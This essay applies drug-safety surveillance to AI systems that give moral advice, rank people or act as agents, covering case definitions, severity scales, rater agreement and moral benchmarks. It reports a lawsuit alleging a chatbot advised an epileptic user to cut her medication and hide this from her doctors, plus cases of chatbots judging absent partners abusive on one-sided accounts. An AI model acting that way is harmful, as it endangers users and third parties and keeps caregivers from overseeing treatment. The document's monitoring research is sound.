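# Post-deployment surveillance for AI systems that make moral judgments

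## AI systems that make moral judgments, and how drug safety works

Post-deployment surveillance means looking for the harms a product does while people are using it. Medicine has done this since the 1960s under the name pharmacovigilance, which is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, chiefly after they reach the market. Hospitals and developers have begun to monitor AI systems in a similar way, mostly to check their accuracy, such as whether a program that reads eye scans still detects disease as well as it did in testing. Some AI systems also make moral judgments, which are advice or decisions about what someone ought to do, who is to blame, or whose claim comes first.

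### Three types of system

The most familiar type is the chatbot that people ask for personal advice. For example, a man might ask one whether he has a duty to take in his father, who can no longer live alone. The chatbot has only the son's account. Bad advice may hurt the son, who might give up a job he needs, or the father, who took no part in the conversation and may never learn of it. If the chatbot tends to give the same answer whenever this question comes up, it may also affect the way many families treat their elderly relatives, by an amount too small to see in any one household.

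Other systems rank or select people. A benefits office has more claims than its staff can check, so software scores each claim for the risk of fraud and investigators open the files with the highest scores. The score is a prediction, but the office uses it to decide who must prove their honesty. The caseworker who uses the software runs little risk. The harm falls on claimants whose payments stop during an investigation, and on a whole group if the software gives higher scores to, say, single parents or recent immigrants. Software of this type also helps rank patients waiting for an organ.

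Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with access to things like email, calendars and payments. Suppose a café manager tells an agent to fill Sunday's shifts. The agent reads the staff's messages and gives a shift to a waiter who had asked a day late for time off to attend a funeral. The manager never asked a moral question, but the agent had to answer one when it decided whose reason for wanting Sunday off mattered more. The waiter is harmed and will probably blame the manager, who may then lose a good employee.

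People disagree about which of these outcomes are errors, and many of those affected would not know that software was involved. Drug safety developed in response to harms that were easier to recognise, though in its founding case the victims were also third parties.

### Why anyone watches medicines after approval

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects. The doctors Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately linked the defects to the drug in 1961, and the company withdrew it in West Germany that November. Britain set up a national scheme for doctors to report suspected side effects in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from several countries in 1968.

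The children had not taken the drug. Doctors noticed them because such malformations were otherwise so rare that a handful in one clinic stood out. An AI system's moral judgment can also harm someone who never used the system, but the harm seldom looks unusual. For example, a family quarrel that follows a chatbot's advice looks like any other family quarrel.

### From the laboratory to approval

A new drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests, then through three phases of trials in people. *Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the usual size and length of each phase. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers learn how the drug acts in the body and how much people tolerate. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts from several months to two years. Phase 3 enrolls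 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It tests whether the drug works and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs that enter phase 1 move on to phase 2, 33% of those move on to phase 3, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so six or seven in every hundred that start get through all three.

Even strict drug trials can miss rare harms because they include too few people. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance that none of them has liver failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. Researchers would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a million patients then take the approved drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

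Making trials larger would not fix all their weaknesses. According to an FDA slide deck, trials are also short, enrol a narrow range of patients, and do not always detect and classify adverse events well. People who have several illnesses or take several medicines often get the drug only after it is approved. The FDA's *Step 5*, the companion guide on monitoring, therefore says it is impossible to have complete safety information at the time of approval.

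Drug regulation has recently shifted further towards evidence gathered after approval. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that one clinical trial would by default be enough for most products, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Former officials had misgivings about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. According to BioPharma Dive, the change accompanies an effort to collect more data after approval, and more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had reached the market on a single pivotal trial.

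### Reports, signals and withdrawal

After a drug is approved, the first source of evidence is spontaneous reporting, which relies on someone noticing a harm, suspecting the product and choosing to report it. Patients, health professionals and manufacturers can report to the FDA. The agency used to handle about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, covering products from drugs and vaccines to cosmetics and animal food. In 2026 it began moving to a single system.

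These reports describe adverse events, which are harms that occur while a product is in use, whether or not the product caused them. If someone takes a new pill on Monday and has a heart attack on Tuesday, the heart attack is an adverse event. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that the product is suspected or has been shown to have caused. Gerald Dal Pan, who directs the FDA's drug surveillance office, explains the difference in the agency's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data*. His reviewers first read the narrative in each report, remove duplicates and apply a case definition, the written criteria for deciding whether an event is of a given kind. They assess whether the drug was responsible only after these steps.

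A lawsuit shows how the terms "adverse event" and "suspected adverse reaction" would apply to a chatbot. Lü Qian (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the parents of a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter dangerous advice on reducing her medication and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and the autopsy found her medication at about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level. Her death is an adverse event whatever the court decides. The parents' allegation makes it a suspected adverse reaction, and proving it would require connecting the chatbot's answers to what she did. OpenAI replied that an earlier model was involved, so an investigator needs to know the model version, which includes the model and its system prompt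 (the developer's standing instructions), settings and tools at the time.

A single report rarely proves that a drug caused harm, so regulators look for signals. A signal is information suggesting a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate. It may come from spontaneous reports, clinical studies or the scientific literature. The European Medicines Agency's guidance *Signal management* warns that a signal does not directly mean that the medicine caused the event. The patient's illness or another drug may have caused it.

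A drug with many reports of harm can have a lower reported rate of harm than a drug with few, if many more people took it. If one medicine has 40 reports of liver failure among 4 million users and another has 10 among 100,000, the reported rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the medicine with fewer reports has the worse record. U.S. Pharmacist's *Reporting Adverse Drug Events* names uncertainty about the denominator, the number of people exposed, as one reason the true frequency of adverse events is hard to estimate. The number of cases is uncertain too, since nobody knows how many people were harmed and didn't report it.

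To get round both gaps, regulators also use active surveillance: searching records for harms instead of waiting for someone to report them. The FDA's Sentinel System holds insurance claims and health records on more than 300 million people. Researchers can use such data to follow up a signal by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

If the evidence holds up, the FDA can require a change to the label, warn the public, order the company to do further studies, or restrict how doctors use the drug. In rare cases it asks the company to take the drug off the market.

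### The transfer to algorithms

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, proposed monitoring software in the same way. Someone at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, asked him how health systems would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning, and he answered that they would need something like pharmacovigilance, "namely algorithmovigilance". Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement* reports his account of the exchange, which he gave at a later conference. The term reached more readers in 2021 through his commentary in *JAMA Network Open* on an IBM study of ways to remove bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression. The Regenstrief Institute's summary of the commentary, *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), defines algorithmovigilance as the evaluation, monitoring, understanding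 and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Embí, who then headed the institute, argued that an algorithm's performance changes with new data, new settings and new ways people interact with it, so a tool that helped patients in one hospital may harm them in another.

Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, reviewed 41 papers and divided the evaluation of medical AI into preclinical, exploratory, definitive and post-market phases, much like those for drugs. They noted that randomised trials were developed for single, fixed interventions, while an AI system may update itself after review. They also noted that the clinical problems AI addresses often lack an agreed right answer, a difficulty that is far more common with moral questions.

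*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how drug safety practices could be transferred to AI. It takes five practices from drug safety, including post-approval evaluation, case reporting and data standards. Post-approval evaluation would test a system again on later data, at other institutions and in other clinical settings, and would also study the people around it. The paper cites a project in Thai clinics that examined how a program for detecting diabetic eye disease affected patients and nurses' decisions. Anyone in contact with the system, including patients, could report a case, and the report would describe the circumstances as well as the technical fault. Data standards would give hospitals a common vocabulary, as MedDRA, a medical dictionary for regulators, does for drug safety. Without one, two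 hospitals may record the same failure under different names.

Causality assessment needs more adaptation. Doctors who suspect a drug can stop it and see whether the symptom goes away, or give it again and see whether the symptom returns. For AI, Balendran and colleagues propose reproducing the error under the same conditions and running ablation studies, which remove components one at a time to find the faulty one. Software is easier to test in one respect, since an engineer can rerun a stored model version on the same input many times. This establishes what caused the output, but not whether the output caused the harm, because nobody can rerun the son's decision about his father with different advice.

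The fifth practice is dissemination. European drug documents sort adverse events into frequency bands, from very common (at least 1 user in 10) to very rare (fewer than 1 in 10,000), which requires knowing the total number of users. Balendran and colleagues want a similar table to accompany each medical AI system, with a plain-language version for patients.

They argue by analogy and report no trial of the scheme. They list ways in which drugs and AI differ: many AI models reach users without standard validation, their performance depends on workflows and other software as well as on patients, and developers can update them far more easily. They write that the ideas also apply outside health care, though the details they work out are all medical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) goes further beyond health care and calls adverse event reporting for AI "a critical first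 step" towards judging regulation on evidence.

Practice lags behind the proposals, even in hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024. Most of those did not check continuously for drift, the change in data or performance that can make a tool unreliable. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit healthcare safety organisation, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI-enabled medical devices in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, was still looking for hospitals to help develop the evaluation framework two weeks before the announcement.

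All of this concerns medical AI, where a later test or diagnosis can often expose a mistake. The analogy with drugs is looser for moral judgments, and some parts of it are weaker than others.

| In drug safety | For AI moral judgments | How well the comparison holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | Model version | Fairly well, if someone has recorded the version. A drug company needs approval to change a formula; a developer can change a system prompt overnight. |
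| Dose | Number and length of conversations, or number of decisions | **Weak.** No unit of exposure exists, and one answer at a bad moment may matter more than a hundred others. |
| Patient | The user, the person ranked, or a third party | **Weak.** The person who uses the system and the person it harms are often different people. |
| Prescriber | The office, hospital or firm that puts the system to use | Fairly well for ranking systems. **Weak** for chatbots and agents, which people use without a professional in between. |
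| Side effect | A harm that follows from the judgment | **Weak.** Doctors can usually agree that a liver has failed; people may not agree that advice was wrong. |

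## What counts as a harmful moral judgment

Anyone who wants to count harmful moral judgments must first write a case definition, because no agreed criteria exist. Drug regulators, by contrast, can count cases of liver failure because doctors usually agree on what one is.

A reviewer could define a harmful moral judgment in at least five ways. The definition could cover judgments that lead to a bad outcome, that breach a law or an agreed norm, that a system reaches by a faulty process, that the affected person rejects on reflection, or that form part of an unequal pattern across groups.

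The same event can count as a case under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose Dana tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her boyfriend, Marc. She says he shouted at her for staying out late and took her car keys. Without asking why he took the keys, the chatbot tells her that this is abuse and that she should leave him, and she moves out the same week. Marc would say he took the keys because she had been drinking.

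### A bad outcome

Counting injuries and losses is the approach closest to drug safety monitoring. The conversation ends before the outcome, so a reviewer would have to find out what happened to Dana and Marc afterwards. This approach misses bad advice that happens to turn out well. Dana's case would count if she slept in her car and lost her job, but not if she moved in with her sister and was happier a year later, even though the chatbot gave the same answer on the same evidence.

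The reviewer also has to decide which losses count as harms. Marc has lost his girlfriend, which looks like a harm if he was trying to stop her from driving drunk, but much less like one if he had been controlling her for years. A reviewer who records every separation as a bad outcome in effect assumes that couples should stay together. Other harms leave no event to record, such as when a chatbot persuades someone to stay in a miserable relationship.

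### Breach of a law or an agreed norm

Under one definition, a moral judgment is harmful if it breaks a rule, such as a law, a professional code or the developer's own policy. This definition works best for systems that public bodies use. For example, if the law forbids a benefits office from using nationality to choose whom to investigate, a reviewer can check whether its software does so. The EU's AI Act already treats some breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents. However, the definition reflects the values of whoever wrote the rule, and it misses any harm that the rule allows.

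Dana's chatbot probably broke no law. A reviewer might turn to informal norms instead, but groups disagree about what good advice is. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured one such difference by comparing advice from four AI models with the top-voted replies to 11,565 posts on Reddit's relationship advice forum. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly the wording favoured leaving the relationship, the Reddit replies scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the replies leaned towards leaving, the top replies scored 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57. The models were inexpensive, and the leading chatbots may behave differently.

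By the forum's norm, Dana's chatbot gave good advice and the cautious models made the error. A counsellor who wants couples to talk first might say the reverse. As van Nuenen points out, the forum's advice assumes that people can afford to leave, and its members agree most on stories that fit a familiar pattern, which are not always the most serious.

### A faulty process

A reviewer can also assess how the system reached its judgment, regardless of the outcome. A confident verdict on a one-sided account would count as a fault, and so would opposite answers to the same facts. The reviewer can find the first fault by reading Dana's conversation, but needs access to the same model version to check whether the chatbot would have answered differently if she had worded her story another way.

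Dana's case meets this definition because the chatbot had only one side of the story, did not ask about the keys and expressed no doubt. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, describes a group of similar real conversations in which the assistant relied only on users' accounts to confirm that their spouses were abusive.

Her case would count even if Marc was abusive and she was right to leave. The definition also misses harmful advice that a chatbot gives after asking sensible questions. And it favours hearing both sides, which can do harm. In one of van Nuenen's examples, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and had started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top Reddit reply told her to plan her exit, while one of the models suggested an open conversation about boundaries and couples counselling. If her husband was dangerous, that conversation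 could have put her at risk. A better rule might require the chatbot to ask about danger before it asks about the partner's reasons.

### Rejection on reflection

Another option is to count a judgment as harmful if the affected person, with time and fuller information, comes to think it was wrong. This is close to the idea of "inauthentic" value judgments in *Who's in Charge?*. The reviewer would have to go back to Dana after, say, six months, tell her what the chatbot had failed to ask, and hear what she thinks now. She may say that the chatbot turned a bad evening into a break-up, or that it told her something she had been avoiding. This definition will appeal more to people who think individuals should judge their own lives than to those who think a family or religious community should have a say.

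Marc is also affected, and he would reject the judgment at once. But most people would reject a chatbot's judgment that they were abusive, even if it was true, so his rejection is weaker evidence of a wrong judgment than Dana's. The definition works worst when a chatbot is persuasive. If Dana spends six months describing the quarrel in the chatbot's words, she may never reject a judgment that was wrong.

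### A skew across groups

Some moral errors can be seen only by comparing results across many judgments. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, took 475 Reddit posts about trouble with a partner and produced four versions of each, changing only the sexes of the two people. Four AI models judged whether each version described partner abuse. All four found abuse less often when a man complained about a woman than when a woman complained about a man. The gap was largest for OpenAI's model, which found abuse in 12.2% of posts when a man complained about a woman and 16.2% when a woman complained about a man, a difference of about 19 posts out of 475. For two of the other models, the gap was under one percentage point.

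To find such a gap, a reviewer would need many conversations, not just Dana's, and would need to know the sex of the people in them. Even then the stories would differ in other ways, because real users do not send in the same quarrel twice with the sexes reversed. So reviewers would also have to run tests that reverse the sexes in the same story, alongside their counts.

These results also don't show which rate is right. Prama and colleagues had no expert verdicts to compare the models with, so the models may have flagged abuse of men too rarely, abuse of women too often, or both. The definition assumes that similar cases should be treated alike, but someone could object that a chatbot should be quicker to warn women because they suffer partner violence more often. Measuring skew would also fail to detect a chatbot that called every quarrel abusive, since it would treat men and women the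 same.

A monitoring scheme can use more than one definition. On the day of Dana's conversation, a reviewer could record that the process was faulty and leave the outcome and her later opinion blank until someone followed up.

### How medicine gets reviewers to agree

Records like these are useful only if different reviewers would fill them in the same way. Medicine starts with a shared dictionary, MedDRA. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) explains that the dictionary sorts its terms into five levels, with 27 broad classes at the top. The bottom level has more than 78,000 specific terms. A patient's description of itching palms, feet and chest becomes "pruritus", so a search finds it together with itching reports from other countries. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, lists "social circumstances"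 as one of the broad classes, so the dictionary already covers a little more than the body.

People who use the same coding dictionary can still disagree about how to code a report. In *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA* (Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025), 26 Norwegian drug-safety officers coded 11 real reports, most of them chosen because they were ambiguous. Only 36% of the answers matched the standard coding, which the researchers had worked out with a MedDRA trainer. Ordinary reports are presumably easier to code. The researchers dropped a twelfth report because they could not agree on its coding.

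Regulators then use a short list of outcomes to identify serious events. UNC's *Serious Adverse Event (SAE)*, a glossary entry for clinical researchers, lists death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect, and events that may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. The FDA describes disability as a "substantial disruption of a person's ability to conduct normal life functions". A reviewer can apply most of this list without judging how bad an event felt.

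In blinded adjudication, reviewers judge each case separately and without facts that might sway them, such as which drug a trial patient took. For a chatbot, this would mean hiding the developer's name and any earlier verdict. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used a version of this for replies in mental-health conversations. Two experts marked each reply as harmful or not without knowing how an AI grader had rated it, and the grader agreed with them on 78 to 87% of replies, depending on the comparison. But if most replies in a sample are harmful, two raters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

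κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *MHSafeEval*, kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Figures from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) show how large the correction for chance agreement can be. Two research assistants read 388 sentences from an advice forum and judged whether each described an action that could do harm. One said yes to 85% of the sentences and the other to 97%, and they agreed on 85%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.85 × 0.97 = 82.45% of the sentences and no to 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.45%, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.829. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829), or about 0.12. If each had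 said yes to half the sentences and they had still agreed on 85%, kappa would have been 0.70. The sample had so few harmless sentences that it gives little evidence either way on whether the assistants could tell harmful sentences from harmless ones.

Reviewers agree more when the question is narrow. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas and marked which option favoured the person described, whether or not it was the better thing to do. Their multi-rater kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.92. The question also affects agreement when AI models do the grading. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covered replies to users with signs of psychosis. Agreement between individual AI graders and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the grader and the criterion.

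Two studies of mental-health chatbots found very different levels of agreement among clinicians. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) splits the safety of a conversation about suicide into as many as 35 questions, mostly yes or no, and puts the most severe harms first. Clinicians who had practised with the questions reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight broader factors. Their intraclass correlation, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30 and was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm.

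The studies used different conversations, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole gap. Narrow questions can also produce agreement by leaving out whatever people disagree about. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists, they found three consistent outlooks behind the ratings. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. If one psychiatrist rates a reply 1 out of 5 and another rates it 5, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

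Reviewers would probably disagree in the same way about whether the advice in Dana's case was harmful. They could more easily agree on whether the chatbot judged someone who wasn't in the conversation, asked about danger, asked for missing facts, or recommended a step that is hard to undo.

### A severity scale for moral harm

A scale is easier to apply when each level comes with an example. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) has an AI model rate how good or bad an act is from −2 to +2. Poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer is a −2, and returning a lost wallet with the cash inside is a +1. A severity scale for moral harm could use examples in the same way, but it would rate what happened to a person. It might look like this:

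| Level | What happened to the person | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No effect | Dana ignores the answer. |
| 1 | Distress or conflict that passes | Dana and Marc do not speak for a week, then make up. |
| 2 | A loss that takes months to repair | Dana pays for a new flat, and Marc struggles with the rent alone. |
| 3 | A lasting loss of home, livelihood, liberty or a close relationship | Marc loses contact with Dana's son, whom he helped to raise. |
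| 4 | Death or a life-threatening injury | A chatbot tells a user that her partner's violence is normal. She stays, and he nearly kills her. |

Reviewers would rate the harm to Dana and Marc separately, since a single score could hide a heavy loss to one of them. They would also need an "unknown" level for cases that nobody has followed up. In a separate entry, they would record whether the chatbot caused the harm. Balendran and colleagues list the categories that drug reviewers use to judge causation, which run from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unassessable". Most break-ups would be "possible" at best, because the person who left, like Dana, may have been about to leave anyway.

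Two reviewers with different moral outlooks could rate each case, and a third could join them if their ratings differ by more than one level. The record should keep all the ratings, as Jafari and colleagues recommend for expert disagreement in general. The scale does not suit group skews well, because it doesn't set how many minor harms, such as passing quarrels, equal one serious harm, such as a lost home.

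### Monitoring without an agreed right answer

A sceptic could accept all this procedure and still object that there is nothing for it to measure. Doctors who disagree about a liver can order another test, but no test will show whether Dana ought to have left. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral problems, and that different ways of combining their opinions give different answers. They conclude that moral ground truth, meaning a set of correct answers to mark a system against, is generally unavailable except in extreme cases. Yet 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed on the moral competence of AI models compared the models' judgments with some reference standard.

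Snoswell and colleagues still see a point in evaluation. They would expect an AI system to be reasonable, as people in a society with many moral views expect of one another. It should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. It should also detect when it has too little information to judge, an ability that only three of the 69 papers tested. Dana's chatbot failed to do this, and a reviewer can say so without deciding whether Marc is abusive.

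Evaluators can also check whether a model is consistent without deciding which verdict is right. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) reworded dilemmas without changing the facts and found that the rate at which a model chose one action could change by up to 99 percentage points. On one dilemma, two models with opposite policies got almost the same overall score, so doing well did not require a particular view. But a consistent model can still be wrong. Dana's chatbot might give the same answer however she told the story and be wrong about Marc every time. Libert and colleagues also warn that training models to do well on such measures could make them rigid.

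In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) suggest that experts could supply part of the missing ground truth by setting out what each ethical theory requires and how it applies to particular cases. The experts would then score a model's reasoning separately from its verdict. For example, if a chatbot claimed to be weighing the consequences for everyone, a reviewer could check whether it had considered Marc at all. No shared dataset of this kind exists yet, and having one would not settle which theory to use.

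The objection therefore holds only for counts of wrong verdicts on questions that divide reasonable people. Reviewers can still count faulty processes, breaches of law and extreme cases, such as a chatbot telling a beaten woman that she deserved it.

### Who writes the definitions

If a regulator recorded a possible harm every time a chatbot told someone "leave him", developers would soon train their chatbots never to say it. Millions of people would then get the same cautious advice because a committee had preferred it. Belli and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own work and write that choosing what an evaluation measures is a question of power.

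Chatbots would not be neutral even without official definitions. The four models in van Nuenen's study came from four companies, and all leaned towards reassurance and talking things through. Nobody had consulted the public about that. Still, a user who dislikes one company's chatbot can try another, whereas an official definition would affect them all. That is a good reason to keep official definitions narrow and leave out contested questions, such as when a person ought to leave a partner.

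Letting people change the definitions also helps. The organisation that maintains MedDRA publishes a new version every March and September, and any user can propose a term. When COVID-19 arrived, it added 68 terms in an extra release in April 2020, as O'Hare and colleagues describe. Its medical officers judge each proposal by accepted medical standards, which have no equivalent in ethics, so a body that defined moral harm would have to consult more widely. Belli and colleagues opened their evaluation to comment for 60 days and invited clinicians, developers, policymakers, advocacy groups and people with experience of the problem. Counsellors and charities that help abused partners would probably respond to a similar consultation on relationship advice. Someone like Marc, who may not know that a chatbot was involved, would be much less likely to respond.

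## Tests before release and what they miss

Unlike a drug company testing a medicine, an AI developer can look for harmful moral judgments cheaply and safely before release. The developer can put thousands of dilemmas to a chatbot in a day, change a word and ask again, and nobody is harmed if the answers are bad.

Most moral tests start with a written dilemma. In some, the model gives a verdict, and the score is how often its verdicts match people's. In others, the model writes a full answer, which graders compare with a person's answer or check against a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain.

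### Matching people's verdicts

Disputes that people post online make convenient test cases because other users have already judged them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 real cases and 51,776 judgments in which commenters call the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable.

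Researchers put each case to a model as many times as commenters had judged it, then compared how often the model and the commenters answered "acceptable". If 55% of commenters judged a man's behavior acceptable and 89% of the model's answers did, the gap would be 0.34. That was about the average gap for OpenAI's models on the cases that split people most evenly. Across all cases the average gap was 0.25, and it was smallest where nearly everyone agreed.

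On divisive cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". A user who describes such a case might therefore hear only one side. The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. The ten values the models mentioned most, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. When Russo and colleagues prompted the models with values that people tend to raise on each topic, the gap shrank, so the models could express more views than they did by default.

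A gap like this does not prove that the model is wrong, since the commenters may be the ones who are wrong. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system which perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would repeat their common mistakes. They conclude that testers should look at the reasoning as well as the verdict.

### Scoring the reasoning

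Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant features of each dilemma, weigh them, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. In the first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 published dilemmas without being told which came from a model. All six models did at least as well as the lay people on all five tasks, even though the researchers had picked the best of several lay answers to each dilemma.

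The researchers suspected that the published dilemmas were too tidy. People who write test cases leave out irrelevant detail, choose words like "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake, and finish with a clear question. So the second experiment used 12 new cases with more irrelevant detail and less loaded language. This time, three of the six models did worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. In a real message, Dana would probably mention the car keys halfway through a long account of the evening.

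The differences were modest. At picking out what mattered, the best model in the first experiment, GPT-4o, would win about 58% of comparisons with a lay answer, while the weakest in the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41%. All six models date from early 2025 or before. The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, which the raters liked no better than the lay ones. Either philosophers are no better at such cases, or the raters could not recognise better reasoning, which would make their ratings of the models less reliable too.

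A rubric relies less on a rater's taste. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 per dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. In Dana's case, an expert might give +3 to asking why Marc took the keys and −3 to telling her to drive off that night. An AI grader then decides which criteria an answer meets.

The test covered 14 models, and the grader scored the reasoning each model wrote before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other and 52.7% of those about identifying them. The 81.1% offers limited reassurance because a model can avoid giving harmful advice by giving little advice of any kind.

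Experts also wrote strong arguments for opposite choices in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1, so the rubrics did not favour one conclusion. Because experts writing about 500 words scored little more than half the maximum, the models' low percentages may partly reflect demanding criteria. Performance on *MOREBENCH* had almost no correlation with performance in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will reason better about moral questions.

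### Three problems with moral tests

Even a high score does not show how the model arrived at its answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. They describe three problems in testing for competence.

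The "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training text. That text includes well-known dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so a good answer to one may be little more than recall. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, explains that the remedy is to write questions no model has seen, designed so that a familiar-looking answer is wrong. One such question involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

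The second problem, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations bear on a case and they interact. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the model's answer changes only with the relevant ones. A test with only one version of each dilemma cannot check this.

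The third problem is pluralism. Moral standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, so one answer key cannot serve a chatbot that people use worldwide. Haas and colleagues suggest that testing may eventually need a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes the problem as a model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding a stable one.

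Competence matters even to someone who only wants to prevent harm. Dana is affected by the advice and not by the reasons behind it, but a test covers a tiny part of what users will ask, and a model that gave good answers for good reasons would be more likely to do so again in an untested case. Haas and colleagues therefore call competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". May does not think current systems have it, though he says future ones might.

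### Verdicts that change with the wording

Like Libert and colleagues, some researchers test for competence by changing things that should not affect a model's verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum without changing the underlying conflict, and tested four models from 2024 and 2025. On a smaller sample, they also changed the instructions that told the model how to answer. The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed.

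| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing; the model judged the same post again | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or an unimportant sentence | 7.5% |
| An added line meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view from which the story is told | 24.3% |
| The model explains first and gives its verdict second | 22.8% |
| The same instructions appear in the system prompt | 22.5% |
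| The model answers freely, with no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Trivial edits to the story changed the verdicts no more than asking the same question twice did. Retelling the story from another point of view changed them much more, especially when "I" became "the main person". Some of that change may be reasonable, since a careful listener trusts a story less when the teller is one of the parties. A verdict that changes because the developer moved the instructions is harder to defend.

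The last row matters most for chatbots, because real users do not supply a list of verdicts. The models blamed the person asking in 38.2% of answers when given a list, but in 9.2% when not. Without a list, they mostly offered support and practical advice. A developer who tested only with a list might therefore overestimate how often its chatbot tells users they are in the wrong.

The 55% figure is less certain than the fall in blame. An AI model sorted the free-form answers into five verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66.1%. They agreed on 88.7% when they only had to decide whether the answer blamed the person asking.

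The models did not always side with the writer. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

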